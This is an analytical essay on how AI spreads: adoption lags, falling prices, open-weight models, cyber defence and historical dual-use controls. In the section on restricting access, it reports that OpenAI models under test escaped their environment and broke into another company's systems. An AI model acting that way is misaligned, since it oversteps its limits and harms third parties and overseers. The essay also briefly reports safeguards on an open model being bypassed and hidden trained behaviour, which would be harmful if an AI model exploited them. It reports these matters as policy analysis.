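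The staff estimates deserve little weight, because the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The square root also matters a lot, since it assumes that labour accounts for half of research progress. If the share is 70%, the required speed-up falls from about six times to 3.7 times. Still, only a large error would remove the acceleration altogether.

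Cotra's calculation also offers some support to Narayanan and Kapoor. If it is right, a tenfold gain in labour only doubled the rate of progress, because researchers still had to wait for experiments. Anthropic is close to an ideal adopter because its work is almost entirely digital, its staff understand the models unusually well, and it can change its procedures without a regulator's approval. A hospital or a navy has far more steps that AI can't speed up.

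Faster AI research could delay some adoption. A firm that spends a year redesigning its work around one model may find that the next model makes the design obsolete, which is a reason to wait. But a much better model may need less redesign, just as an employee with good judgement needs fewer written instructions. The second effect seems likely to be stronger for office work. For work that involves buildings, vehicles or patients, adoption of even a perfect model would have to wait for other things to change.

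I therefore expect AI to spread faster than electricity did, but unevenly. I expect large changes in software and research this decade, and much slower ones in hospitals, heavy industry and most of the armed forces.

### Which effects would appear first?

The table compares two rough scenarios. In the short-lag one, organisations need about ten years from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 to reorganise around AI. In the long-lag one, AI follows electricity's timetable.

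| Effect | Short lag | Long lag |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted hacking and espionage | Already visible | Already visible |
| Clear gains in national productivity | Early 2030s | Around 2050 |
| Change across whole armed forces | Mid-to-late 2030s | 2050s or later |

Hacking comes first in both scenarios because hackers have little to reorganise. The rest of the armed forces may not change soon after. Russia, for example, had early success with jamming, but its army could not use telephones.

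If the lag were short, the economic and military effects would arrive only a few years apart. Armed forces would have little time to learn from civilian experience, and a country that was slow to adopt AI could fall behind in productivity and military strength at almost the same time. Long-lived equipment would still slow the military effects, since a ship that enters service in 2030 may sail until 2060.

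If the lag is long, AI companies could earn a great deal and hackers could do serious damage for two decades while national productivity barely changes. Productivity could even appear to fall, an effect known as the J-curve. Investors might conclude that AI had failed, and governments might treat it mainly as a security problem because its security effects would be the easiest to see. Civilian gains would come next, followed by broad military gains as armed forces drew on the engineers and suppliers that civilian adoption had produced. A defence ministry that wanted early warning of these military changes would learn more from how shipping companies and manufacturers reorganise their work than from the latest weapons demonstration.

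## What happens when a capability becomes cheap and widely available?

Organisations may take years to reorganise around AI, but the price of a given AI capability falls quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, Emberson and Roodman (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost about $7.70 in a year and $0.59 in two.

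The estimate rests on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which in January 2025 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question, roughly 725 times less.

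Prices fall fastest just after a capability appears, by 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. If the decline slows steadily between those rates, a task that initially cost $100 would cost about $2.70 after one year and $0.29 after two. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competitors and better technology bring the price down.

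Other estimates differ a good deal. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year, while CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* puts it at about 30-fold for the year to August 2026. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, also asked how much of the decline comes from investors subsidizing users. The question is fair given the industry's large losses, but subsidies can't explain most of a 725-fold fall. If OpenAI had sold o3 at cost and Luna at half its cost, the underlying fall would still be about 360-fold.

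### Access and performance

Cheaper computing helps the leaders as well as those trying to catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects, adapting an idea that Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, had applied to data. Their subject is the cost of training a model, whereas Epoch AI's figures concern the price of using one. They write a model's performance p as

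p = fₐ(fₕ(i)),

where i is the money a developer spends on computing for training, fₕ is how many operations the money buys, and fₐ is how much performance the operations yield. Better chips improve fₕ and better algorithms improve fₐ. A given performance then takes less money, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance, so the leaders can reach something new (the performance effect).

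Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips doubled their performance per dollar about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computing needed for one image-recognition task every nine months. Together these cut training costs about 3.6-fold a year. Suppose a new capability first requires a $100 million training run. At that rate, a company with $10 million could match it after about 1.8 years, and a university group with $100,000 after about 5.4 years. But by the time the smaller company catches up to that capability, the leader's $100 million buys training that would have cost $1 billion at the start. Leaders have also tended to increase their budgets faster than anyone else, which widens the gap further.

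The leader's advantage shrinks where extra performance stops being useful. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from a slightly better digit reader, and latecomers have caught up. But in a contest such as share trading or a lawsuit, even a small advantage over the opponent can be worth a lot.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, followers don't have to pay to train their own. The university group can download the model and pay only to run it, instead of waiting 5.4 years.

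### Profits, users and everyday use

As in the contract-review example, a developer's profit on an old capability shrinks once rivals match it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* similarly concludes that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, by the economist Tabarrok (2026), adds that the leaders' own models keep getting cheaper at any given level of capability, so open models threaten them less than it seems. For example, OpenAI undercut o3 with another of its own models, so it could keep its customers even as it gave up its old profit margin.

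Users pay less for what they already bought and start to buy things that used to be too expensive. Suppose a housing association wants to translate documents for its tenants. Each year it has 20 court papers, 500 tenancy agreements and 10,000 routine letters. A translation is worth $150 for each court paper, $20 for each agreement and $2 for each letter.

| | Price per document | Documents translated | Total spending | Gain to the association |
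|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $100 | 20 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| After one year | $7.70 | 520 | $4,000 | $9,000 |
| After two years | $0.59 | 10,520 | $6,200 | $26,800 |

The association spends three times as much on translation even though the price has fallen by more than 99%. CatalystNeuro expects spending on AI in general to rise in the same way as prices fall, since much useful work needs only a good-enough model applied thousands of times. Developers' revenue from an old capability can therefore grow while their profit on each use disappears.

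The example leaves out the cost of checking. Another of Roodman and Bye's readers, Mira, objected that finished work also requires retries, verification and a person to approve it, and that these costs probably fall much more slowly. If an employee had to check every letter for $3 each, the association would never translate the routine ones, however cheap the model became.

By the second year, more than half of the association's gain comes from routine letters that few people would think of as an AI application. AI use often spreads through ordinary tasks like these. In a survey listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five of 1,106 employed Americans said that AI now does work they once handed to a colleague or contractor. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. Nobody has measured nearly as well how much attention these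 uses get, but people have little reason to notice a tool that works reliably inside another product. A customer whose pharmacy texts to say that a prescription is ready may not know that a model was involved, or which one.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag between open-weight models and the frontier depends on what is compared:

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight and best closed models on Epoch AI's general index, 2026 | About 4 months |
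| Open-weight and closed models on AISI's cyber tests | 4–7 months |
| GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits | About 5 months |
| Open models that run on a consumer graphics card and the frontier, 2025 | Up to 12 months |

The Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, released the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August 2026. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

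Which lag matters depends on the user. A state or a large criminal group can rent servers to run the biggest open models, so for them the lag is four to seven months. Somebody with one gaming computer has to wait for a smaller model. All four figures start from the date a developer announced or released its model. Developers often have stronger unreleased models, so open-weight models are further behind the best existing models than these figures indicate.

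Some of the catching up may depend on access to American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. If so, stricter checks on customers could lengthen the lag for future models, but they would not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

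### Chinese models in American companies

The two committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published that report on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation into why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. The case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of the coding tool Cursor). Companies use these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American systems. The chairmen concede that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the same price and performance.

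Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to run an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another version to summarise support cases. The House committees had to request documents and briefings to learn this, and they found that much of the wider use of Chinese models is hard to track.

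The chairmen compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying its equipment because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace Chinese network equipment. The chairmen warn that removing the models could likewise take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

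The comparison is weaker for dependence on a supplier than for hidden risks. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on American infrastructure, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Nobody in Beijing can switch off a downloaded copy. The chairmen point out that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. A company cut off in this way would keep its old model and lose only the updates. With prices falling so quickly, that would soon be a disadvantage, but the company could move to another model. The chairmen say that replacing a model can take "months of work", but that is still much easier than replacing equipment on thousands of phone masts.

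Hidden behaviour is a better reason for concern, because running a model on an American server doesn't change what its developer trained it to do. Ordinary tests may miss a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances, and a company can adapt and rename a model so that its customers don't know where it came from. The evidence published so far shows that hidden behaviour is possible, but not that Airbnb's assistant, for example, has done anything harmful.

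Jared Grogan argues the opposite about control in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*. He thinks open weights suit governments particularly well because no supplier can withdraw them by changing its policy or going bankrupt. He is right about continuity of supply, but a government can have a model's weights without understanding how the model will behave. It could get both continuity and understanding by training or commissioning its own open-weight model, and the chairmen's first recommendation is to build an American alternative.

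### When an old danger declines

As a capability with military or criminal uses spreads, the state that had it first loses its exclusive advantage, and more people could misuse it. An intelligence agency with the only model that can find a certain software flaw can exploit the flaw secretly for months. Once the model is public, rivals and gangs that steal from banks can find the same flaw.

The total danger can still decline later, because it depends on the number of vulnerable targets as well as the number of attackers with access. Multiplying the two gives a rough index of the danger. In the invented figures below, the number of capable attackers grows quickly, then levels off once everyone who wants the capability has it. Defenders start with 1,000 vulnerable systems and repair half of those remaining every six months in the fast case, or a tenth in the slow case.

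| Months | Attackers | Vulnerable systems, fast repair | Danger, fast repair | Vulnerable systems, slow repair | Danger, slow repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 100 | 500 | 5.0 | 900 | 9.0 |
| 12 | 300 | 250 | 7.5 | 810 | 24.3 |
| 18 | 400 | 125 | 5.0 | 729 | 29.2 |
| 24 | 400 | 63 | 2.5 | 656 | 26.2 |

Danger rises while the number of attackers grows proportionally faster than repair reduces the weaknesses they can exploit, and falls once repair is faster. If repair is fast, danger peaks a year after the capability appears and drops by two-thirds over the following year. If repair is slow, the peak is about four times as high, and there is hardly any improvement two years after the capability appears.

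A head start helps defenders more when they can make repairs quickly. Six months of work before the first attacker gained access would halve the danger at every date in the fast-repair case, but reduce it by only a tenth in the slow-repair case.

The index applies only to a fixed capability. A stronger model finds flaws that the old one missed, and programmers keep writing code with new flaws, so the overall danger can rise even as each old threat declines.

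### The defender's window

Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has argued that defenders have a temporary advantage of this kind in cyber security. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* defines the defender's window as the gap between the defences that organisations have in place and the capabilities that are widely available. Defenders can use frontier models while most attackers depend on weaker public ones, and they can show a model their own source code. (The company draws the gap as a set of curves, which it describes as illustrative and neither measured nor forecast.)

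In *The Defender’s Window*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman describes asking a publicly available model to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. He expects lasting advantages for defence, because developers can train models to write more secure code and to prove mathematically that a program has no flaws of a certain kind.

A personal website like Brockman's has one owner, and nobody suffers if it goes offline for an hour. OpenAI recently needed more than 250 people, working as if in an emergency, to find and fix flaws in its own systems. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* acknowledges that many organisations that supply water, electricity and local services have few staff, small budgets and ageing systems. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* notes that some of these systems can't be repaired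 without interrupting an essential service. Many hospitals and water companies will therefore be slower to fix flaws than the owner of a personal website.

The best test so far is the period between Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April and the arrival, about five months later, of GLM-5.3, a model of similar ability that was free to download. Defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software in that time, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. But repairing flaws is much slower than finding them, and organisations also have to install each fix. An attacker may even learn from a published fix where to look in systems that don't yet have it.

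Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. All five researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, though the government's assessment supports their findings about GLM-5.3's abilities. Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards altogether, which the House committees estimate costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

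Widespread harm had not followed by early October. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. Stewart cites Epoch AI data in which cyber incidents had stayed flat since Anthropic released Fable 5. Both findings count against the more alarming predictions, but a month is a short time to plan and carry out a serious attack, and victims often take longer to notice one. Attacks are also hard to attribute, because an attacker who runs a model on his own machines leaves no record with its developer.

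An attacker may already have done damage with an older open model. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks within a few days. According to press accounts that the House committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. If so, some defenders were still vulnerable even to attacks using a model weaker than GLM-5.3.

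Restricting who may use a model also can't protect against the model's own behaviour. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, the models combined previously unknown flaws with leaked passwords to escape the test environment and break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The models had not been released, so a policy on who may use them would have made no difference.

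### Biology

Biology is closer to the slow case. Once a software fix exists, millions of computers can install it overnight, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time. Better models may speed up development, but Pilz and colleagues doubt that a superior model would be enough, since even a very capable protein predictor might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

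Defenders would therefore do better to use any delay to make attacks harder to carry out. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and having companies that make DNA screen orders for parts of dangerous pathogens. These measures would still work after the knowledge had spread. The difficulty Hong's beginners had in the laboratory also gives some protection, at least for now.

A head start is also less certain in biology. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in the expensive general models of a few large developers, whom governments can watch. Specialised biological models may be an exception. The protein predictor AlphaFold took about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of the lower threshold that Executive Order 14110 set for biological models. A university could train a model with that much computation without a government noticing.

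### Is delay worth the trouble?

There is a strong case that nobody can stop a capability from spreading. Chips and algorithms improve in many countries at once, researchers take their knowledge to new employers, and spies can steal weights. Once weights are public, no one can recall them. Even if every leading developer refused to release a dangerous model, cheaper training would let somebody else build it later. Zhipu produced GLM-5.3 despite being on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the company.

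Delay can still help. Five months is enough time to fix a browser and get the new version to most of its users, though not to rebuild a water company's control system. Developers of open models can also delay release. Zhipu temporarily withheld GLM-5.3's weights, citing safety, and a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI believed this was a first for a Chinese laboratory (ChinaTechNews, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

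Delay hurts defenders who can't get the restricted model. Anthropic's first fifty or so partners included some of the richest companies in the world. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* describes hospitals, school districts and water utilities that often can't operate frontier cyber models themselves, and OpenAI's plan to reach them through security contractors. That would help, though the capability could leak from any contractor with access. Defenders don't need permission to use a public model, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders as well as attackers.

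The case for delaying a model's release is strongest when defenders have a specific repair to make and the people who must make it have access to the model. Withholding a model for six months does very little for hospitals that spend those months waiting for a contractor. The delay would help them far more if governments paid for the contractors and for staff to install the fixes.

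## How did the balance between commerce and security shift for earlier technologies?

Long before AI, governments had to choose between restricting a technology and letting civilians use it. Integrated circuits, encryption, commercial satellites and nuclear power all mattered to both armed forces and businesses, and the balance shifted differently in each case. It can shift toward commerce when civilian customers come to buy more of the technology than armed forces do, or when the government loosens its controls. Integrated circuits are the clearest example of the first, and the other three cases are mainly about controls.

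### Integrated circuits

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines many transistors and their connections on one piece of silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated an early version in 1958, without government funding. The armed forces were already paying for research on miniature electronics, including $26 million for an Army programme, but *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) points out that the integrated circuit fitted none of their projects.

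The government mattered more as a customer. The Computer History Museum's *1962* explains that the first chips were slow and cost many times as much as the separate transistors they replaced. IBM, then the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, decided not to use chips in its new 360 series of computers. Missile and spacecraft designers had more reason to pay for them, because chips saved weight and power and reduced the number of connections that could fail. In 1961 Texas Instruments showed the Air Force a computer in which 587 chips did the work of 8,500 ordinary components. The next year NASA chose chips for the Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile.

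Slomovic gives the yearly American figures, some of which are estimates:

| Year | Total chip shipments | Shipments to the US government | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4m | $4m | 100% |
| 1963 | $16m | $15m | 94% |
| 1964 | $41m | $35m | 85% |
| 1965 | $79m | $57m | 72% |
| 1966 | $148m | $78m | 53% |
| 1967 | $228m | $98m | 43% |
| 1968 | $312m | $115m | 37% |

The US government spent almost 29 times as much on chips in 1968 as in 1962, but its share of purchases fell because other customers went from buying none to buying $197 million worth a year. By 1978 its share had fallen to 10%, according to *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011).

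Prices fell because manufacturers learned from experience. Mowery cites an estimate that production costs dropped by 20–30% each time a company's total output to date doubled. Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965) put the average price at about $20 in 1963 and projected that it would be $1 by 1970. (Estimates for the early years vary, and some are as high as $50.) If prices followed costs and each doubling cut them by 25%, the number of doublings n needed to get from $20 to $1 would be given by

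20 × 0.75ⁿ = 1,

so n is about 10.4, and total output would have to grow roughly 1,400-fold. The first few doublings take few chips, and the government could pay for those by itself. Only a mass market could pay for the last few.

*Computers and Semiconductors* (Langlois, 2019) finds that computer makers soon replaced the government as the main source of demand for chips. Cheaper chips lowered the price of computers, so more computers were sold and demand for chips grew. Military buyers had helped new companies enter the industry, because they bought from any company that could deliver and often wanted a second supplier for the same part. Using second suppliers also spread technical knowledge between rivals.

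This is a case of spin-off, the movement of technology from military to civilian use. The civilian products were usually different chips, made by companies that had gained their experience on military orders. It is harder to say how much the industry owed to the military. Robert Noyce, who ran the semiconductor business of Fairchild, a military supplier, wrote in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that an initial $2 million of government spending had grown into about $100 million of research and development. But Texas Instruments saw the commercial potential from the beginning, so a civilian market would probably have developed without the military, though later.

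By the 1970s, technology was also moving from civilian to military use, which is called spin-on. Intel's 1971 microprocessor, for example, grew out of demand from calculator makers. By then the armed forces were difficult customers because they wanted chips that could survive radiation and extreme temperatures, and wanted the same part for as long as a weapon stayed in service. The quantities they bought also mattered less and less to manufacturers.

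The Pentagon tried to regain its influence with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme, which began in 1979 with a budget of about $200 million that had grown to nearly $1 billion by 1988. The Pentagon wanted to share the results among defence contractors and restrict commercial sales, while the companies hoped to sell the chips commercially and keep the technology from their rivals. Intel refused to take part, partly because security rules might have limited what it could sell. Companies had long worried about such rules. In 1948 Bell Labs told the military about the transistor only a week before announcing it, for fear that officials would classify it.

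Slomovic reports that the programme met the technical goals of its first phase. Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) finds that it produced no major advances and succeeded mainly in pushing chip makers towards long-term research. Either way, chips were no less important to the armed forces than before, but the forces now depended on an industry they could no longer direct.

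### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the time needed to try them all. Breaking a 56-bit key this way takes about 65,000 (2¹⁶) times as long as breaking a 40-bit key.

The United States long treated encryption as a munition. In the early 1990s the State Department generally let companies export commercial products with 40-bit keys, but restricted stronger ones. As shopping and banking moved online, more customers abroad wanted the stronger products.

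The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* sets out both sides' arguments. American companies said that making a separate, weaker version for export was impractical, and that foreign customers could buy strong encryption from foreign suppliers. Officials replied that a government responsible for national security and law enforcement should not help strong encryption to spread, even if it was available elsewhere. The American officials had a point, because many criminals and foreign officials who would never have looked for a specialist product would have used strong encryption if it came with their ordinary software.

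The Clinton administration's compromise was key recovery, in which a third party would hold a spare key that the police could obtain. Businesses could see some use for this, since employees lose keys. But companies and privacy groups objected to the government's role in choosing who held the keys, and worried about who else might gain access. The administration gave up the requirement in stages:

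| Date | Main change in US export rules |
|---|---|
| December 1996 | The Commerce Department takes over commercial encryption. Companies can export 56-bit products if they promise to develop key recovery within two years. |
| 1998 | They can export 56-bit products without that promise, and stronger ones to users such as insurers and foreign subsidiaries of American companies. |
| January 2000 | After a technical review, they can export keys of any length to most non-government customers, except in seven countries that the US lists as sponsors of terrorism. |
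| October 2000 | Exports to 23 countries, including EU members, become easier still, even for government customers. |

In 1999, House committees split along the lines of their responsibilities over a bill to relax export controls on encryption. The Judiciary Committee approved it, while the Armed Services and Intelligence committees produced much more restrictive versions. That May, a federal appeals court added to the pressure for change by ruling that the controls unconstitutionally restricted speech, because programmers use source code to communicate ideas. Commerce was therefore an important reason for the change, but not the only one.

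The security agencies lost the plan for spare keys and most of their power to keep strong encryption out of ordinary products abroad. They kept the technical review, which presumably also taught them how new products worked, and companies had to report many exports after making them. The Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* stresses that the government could still review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern". The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* concludes that the new rules seemed to satisfy industry, though privacy groups still worried about surveillance.

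Looser encryption rules also had security benefits. The department's *2003 Foreign Policy Report* (2003) says the government had a "critical interest" in protecting sensitive information, including that of private companies. If a bank can't encrypt its transfers properly, both American and foreign spies can read them more easily. Officials were partly trading one security aim for another, which made industry's demands easier to accept.

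### Commercial satellites

The United States tightened its controls on commercial satellites in 1976, when it began regulating them as munitions. It loosened those controls in 1996 by moving the satellites to the Commerce Department, which has lighter rules for dual-use goods.

In the same year a Chinese rocket failed while carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral. According to *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020), an insurance broker wanted an explanation before insuring more launches, so the Chinese launch company set up a review that included engineers from Loral and Hughes, another American satellite maker, but no US officials. The US government later fined both companies heavily over allegations that they had helped China work out why its rockets failed, knowledge that could also improve ballistic missiles. In 1998 Congress voted to put satellites back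 under the munitions rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), from 1999.

The alleged breach mainly concerned the rocket. The Commerce Department's licence for the satellite had never allowed the companies to share information about launch vehicles. Congress was paying much more attention to satellites in 1998 than in 1996, although they had not become more dangerous. This change came more than twenty years after the United States first controlled satellites, when the civilian industry was already well established.

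Manufacturers said that the stricter rules drove customers away. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) summarises a 2007 study by the Commerce Department and the Air Force, which found that the US share of satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. The study estimated that the rules cost American companies an average of $588 million a year in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. Some European manufacturers advertised "ITAR-free" satellites.

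Other estimates vary widely. The 2014 assessment estimated lost sales at $988 million to $2 billion for 2009–12, or roughly $250–500 million a year. The industry's own association claims $21 billion for 1999–2009 (Space Daily, *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*), or around $2 billion a year, more than three times the government's estimate for the middle of that period.

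The government's estimates rely on surveys of companies that wanted lighter rules and could not know which sales they would otherwise have won. Hoffner also shows that the fall in market share is weak evidence. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three or more years after the order. Much of the revenue for 1996–98 therefore came from satellites ordered under the old munitions rules. The later decline coincided with the dot-com collapse, which bankrupted several American satellite companies. By 2013 the US share had reached 69%, although the munitions rules were still in force.

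A few expensive launches can change market share a lot in a single year, and the industry as a whole can recover even if some companies lost sales. The controls probably led to some lost sales, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that they were pushing the United States out of the market. ITAR-free satellites had almost disappeared by the time Congress acted, and the best-selling model turned out to contain American parts whose suppliers should have obtained licences.

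By then, looser rules also had support from a 2012 report to Congress by the Departments of Defense and State, *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy*, which reviewed the risks of removing satellites from the munitions list. According to Defense Daily, the report found that satellites for television, communications and mapping had become mainly civilian over the previous 15 years. The White House added in a summary of the findings that other advanced space-faring countries controlled commercial satellites as dual-use goods, not munitions.

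The government moved many commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's list in 2014, but companies still could not sell to China, and 16 critical space technologies remained on the munitions list. Hoffner thinks the ban on sales to China made the reform acceptable to Congress because it removed the risk that had caused the trouble in the 1990s. Officials are still adjusting the balance. Under a recent space policy quoted in CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch*, the State and Commerce departments are to update their export policies every two years.

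### Nuclear technology

Nuclear technology began as a weapon. Scientists discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms could split, and the United States tested a bomb in 1945. A reactor first produced electricity in 1951. Military technology was then successfully adapted for civilian use, and the most common type of power reactor today descends from those that the US Navy developed for submarines. More than 400 reactors now supply roughly 9% of the world's electricity.

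Concern about weapons persisted alongside the civilian use of nuclear technology. The United States let private companies own reactors from 1954, but only under government licence. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporting countries agreed on stricter rules.

The civilian and military uses are difficult to separate because they share materials and equipment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that splits most easily. Many power reactors need about 4%, while a weapon typically uses about 90%. Each kilogram of uranium-235 is contained in about 140 kilograms of natural uranium, 25 kilograms of reactor fuel or 1.1 kilograms of weapons material, so making reactor fuel removes most of the unwanted uranium. By the standard measure of enrichment work, this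 is about two-thirds of the work needed to make weapons material. A country with a large civilian enrichment plant is therefore close to having a military one.

Controls on nuclear materials have worked better than secrecy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One, by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. But knowing how a bomb works isn't enough to build one, and enrichment plants are expensive and hard to hide. The early Baruch Plan for international ownership failed, but inspections and export controls have helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine.

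### What separates the cases?

Four features could explain the different outcomes. The ratings below are rough judgements about the period when each balance was changing:

| | Chips | Encryption | Satellites | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian market | Very large | Growing very fast | Moderate | Large |
| Available from other countries | Little at first, then widely | Widely | Increasingly | From several countries |
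| Can rules separate the uses? | Partly, by type of chip | By customer | By component and country | Poorly |
| Possible harm from one misuse | Limited | Serious | Serious, through missile technology | Catastrophic |
| Outcome | Civilian buyers took over | Mostly free for export | Tightened, then partly freed | Strict controls remain |

A large civilian market is not enough to loosen controls. Nuclear plants generate about 2,700 terawatt-hours a year, worth some $160 billion at an illustrative $60 per megawatt-hour. That is far more than the world spends on building commercial satellites, yet governments loosened controls on satellites first.

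Foreign availability has had opposite effects. It was one of the best arguments for freeing encryption, because American controls could not stop a foreign customer from buying elsewhere. When more countries became able to supply nuclear technology, the suppliers agreed on stricter controls. A simple inequality can explain the difference. A control is worth keeping if

s × H > C,

where s is the number of dangerous users it stops, H is the harm each would do and C is the cost to everyone else. Suppose a control costs legitimate users $1 billion a year. If foreign suppliers serve most buyers and the control stops only ten dangerous users, each of whom would do $10 million of damage, it prevents $100 million of harm and is not worth keeping. If one of the ten would destroy a city, it clearly is.

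Online commerce raised the commercial cost of controlling encryption (C), while foreign products made the controls less effective (s). The rocket investigations led Congress to raise its estimate of the potential harm from satellite exports (H), and the later ban on sales to China kept much of the protection at a lower commercial cost. The potential harm from nuclear technology is so large that even leaky controls are worth their cost. Destructive potential therefore seems to matter most, because it determines how much the other features matter.

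Whether rules can separate uses has more influence on the form of the controls. American officials could not make an encryption program that protected banks but not spies, so they distinguished between customers. Satellite rules could distinguish between components and between countries. Both approaches let officials satisfy most of the civilian market while keeping control over the sales that worried them most.

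These features explain where the balance ended up better than they explain when it moved. The satellite market and technology were much the same in 1998 as in 1996, but Congress reversed the policy because of an investigation. A similar investigation five years earlier might have prevented the 1996 transfer.

### Which features does frontier AI share?

Frontier AI has been mainly a civilian technology from the start, unlike chips, almost all of which were bought by the armed forces in 1962. The four Pentagon contracts of 2025 are tiny compared with Anthropic's commercial revenue. Military use of frontier models is therefore mostly spin-on, meaning that the military adopts civilian technology. The Pentagon's position resembles the one it had with chip makers in the 1980s, because a supplier with so many other customers can refuse the Pentagon's terms. Intel stayed out of the Pentagon's chip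 programme to protect its commercial sales, while Anthropic's dispute was about how the military could use its models. Neither company needed the government's business to survive.

AI is most like encryption in its market and foreign availability. The civilian market is growing quickly, and open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are close behind the frontier. Anyone can copy a downloaded model across a border as easily as an encryption program. Today's thresholds for training compute also resemble the old limits on key length. Both gave officials a number they could check, and both started to look outdated within a few years. Key length was the better measure because it determines exactly how many keys an attacker has to try, while two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in what they can do.

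Frontier AI differs from encryption most in the harm it can cause. Encryption mostly hides what people do, so a criminal who obtains it still has to carry out the crime, whereas a frontier model can do some of the work, such as finding a software flaw and writing the attack. An attack on one well-chosen target could do a lot of damage. This is a reason to expect governments to keep more control over the strongest models than they kept over encryption.

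Whether AI also resembles nuclear technology depends largely on biology. A model that let many untrained people build a dangerous virus would raise H to roughly the nuclear level, and its widespread availability would then be a reason for stricter controls. Hong's laboratory trial found no clear sign of such an effect, but it tested models from mid-2025.

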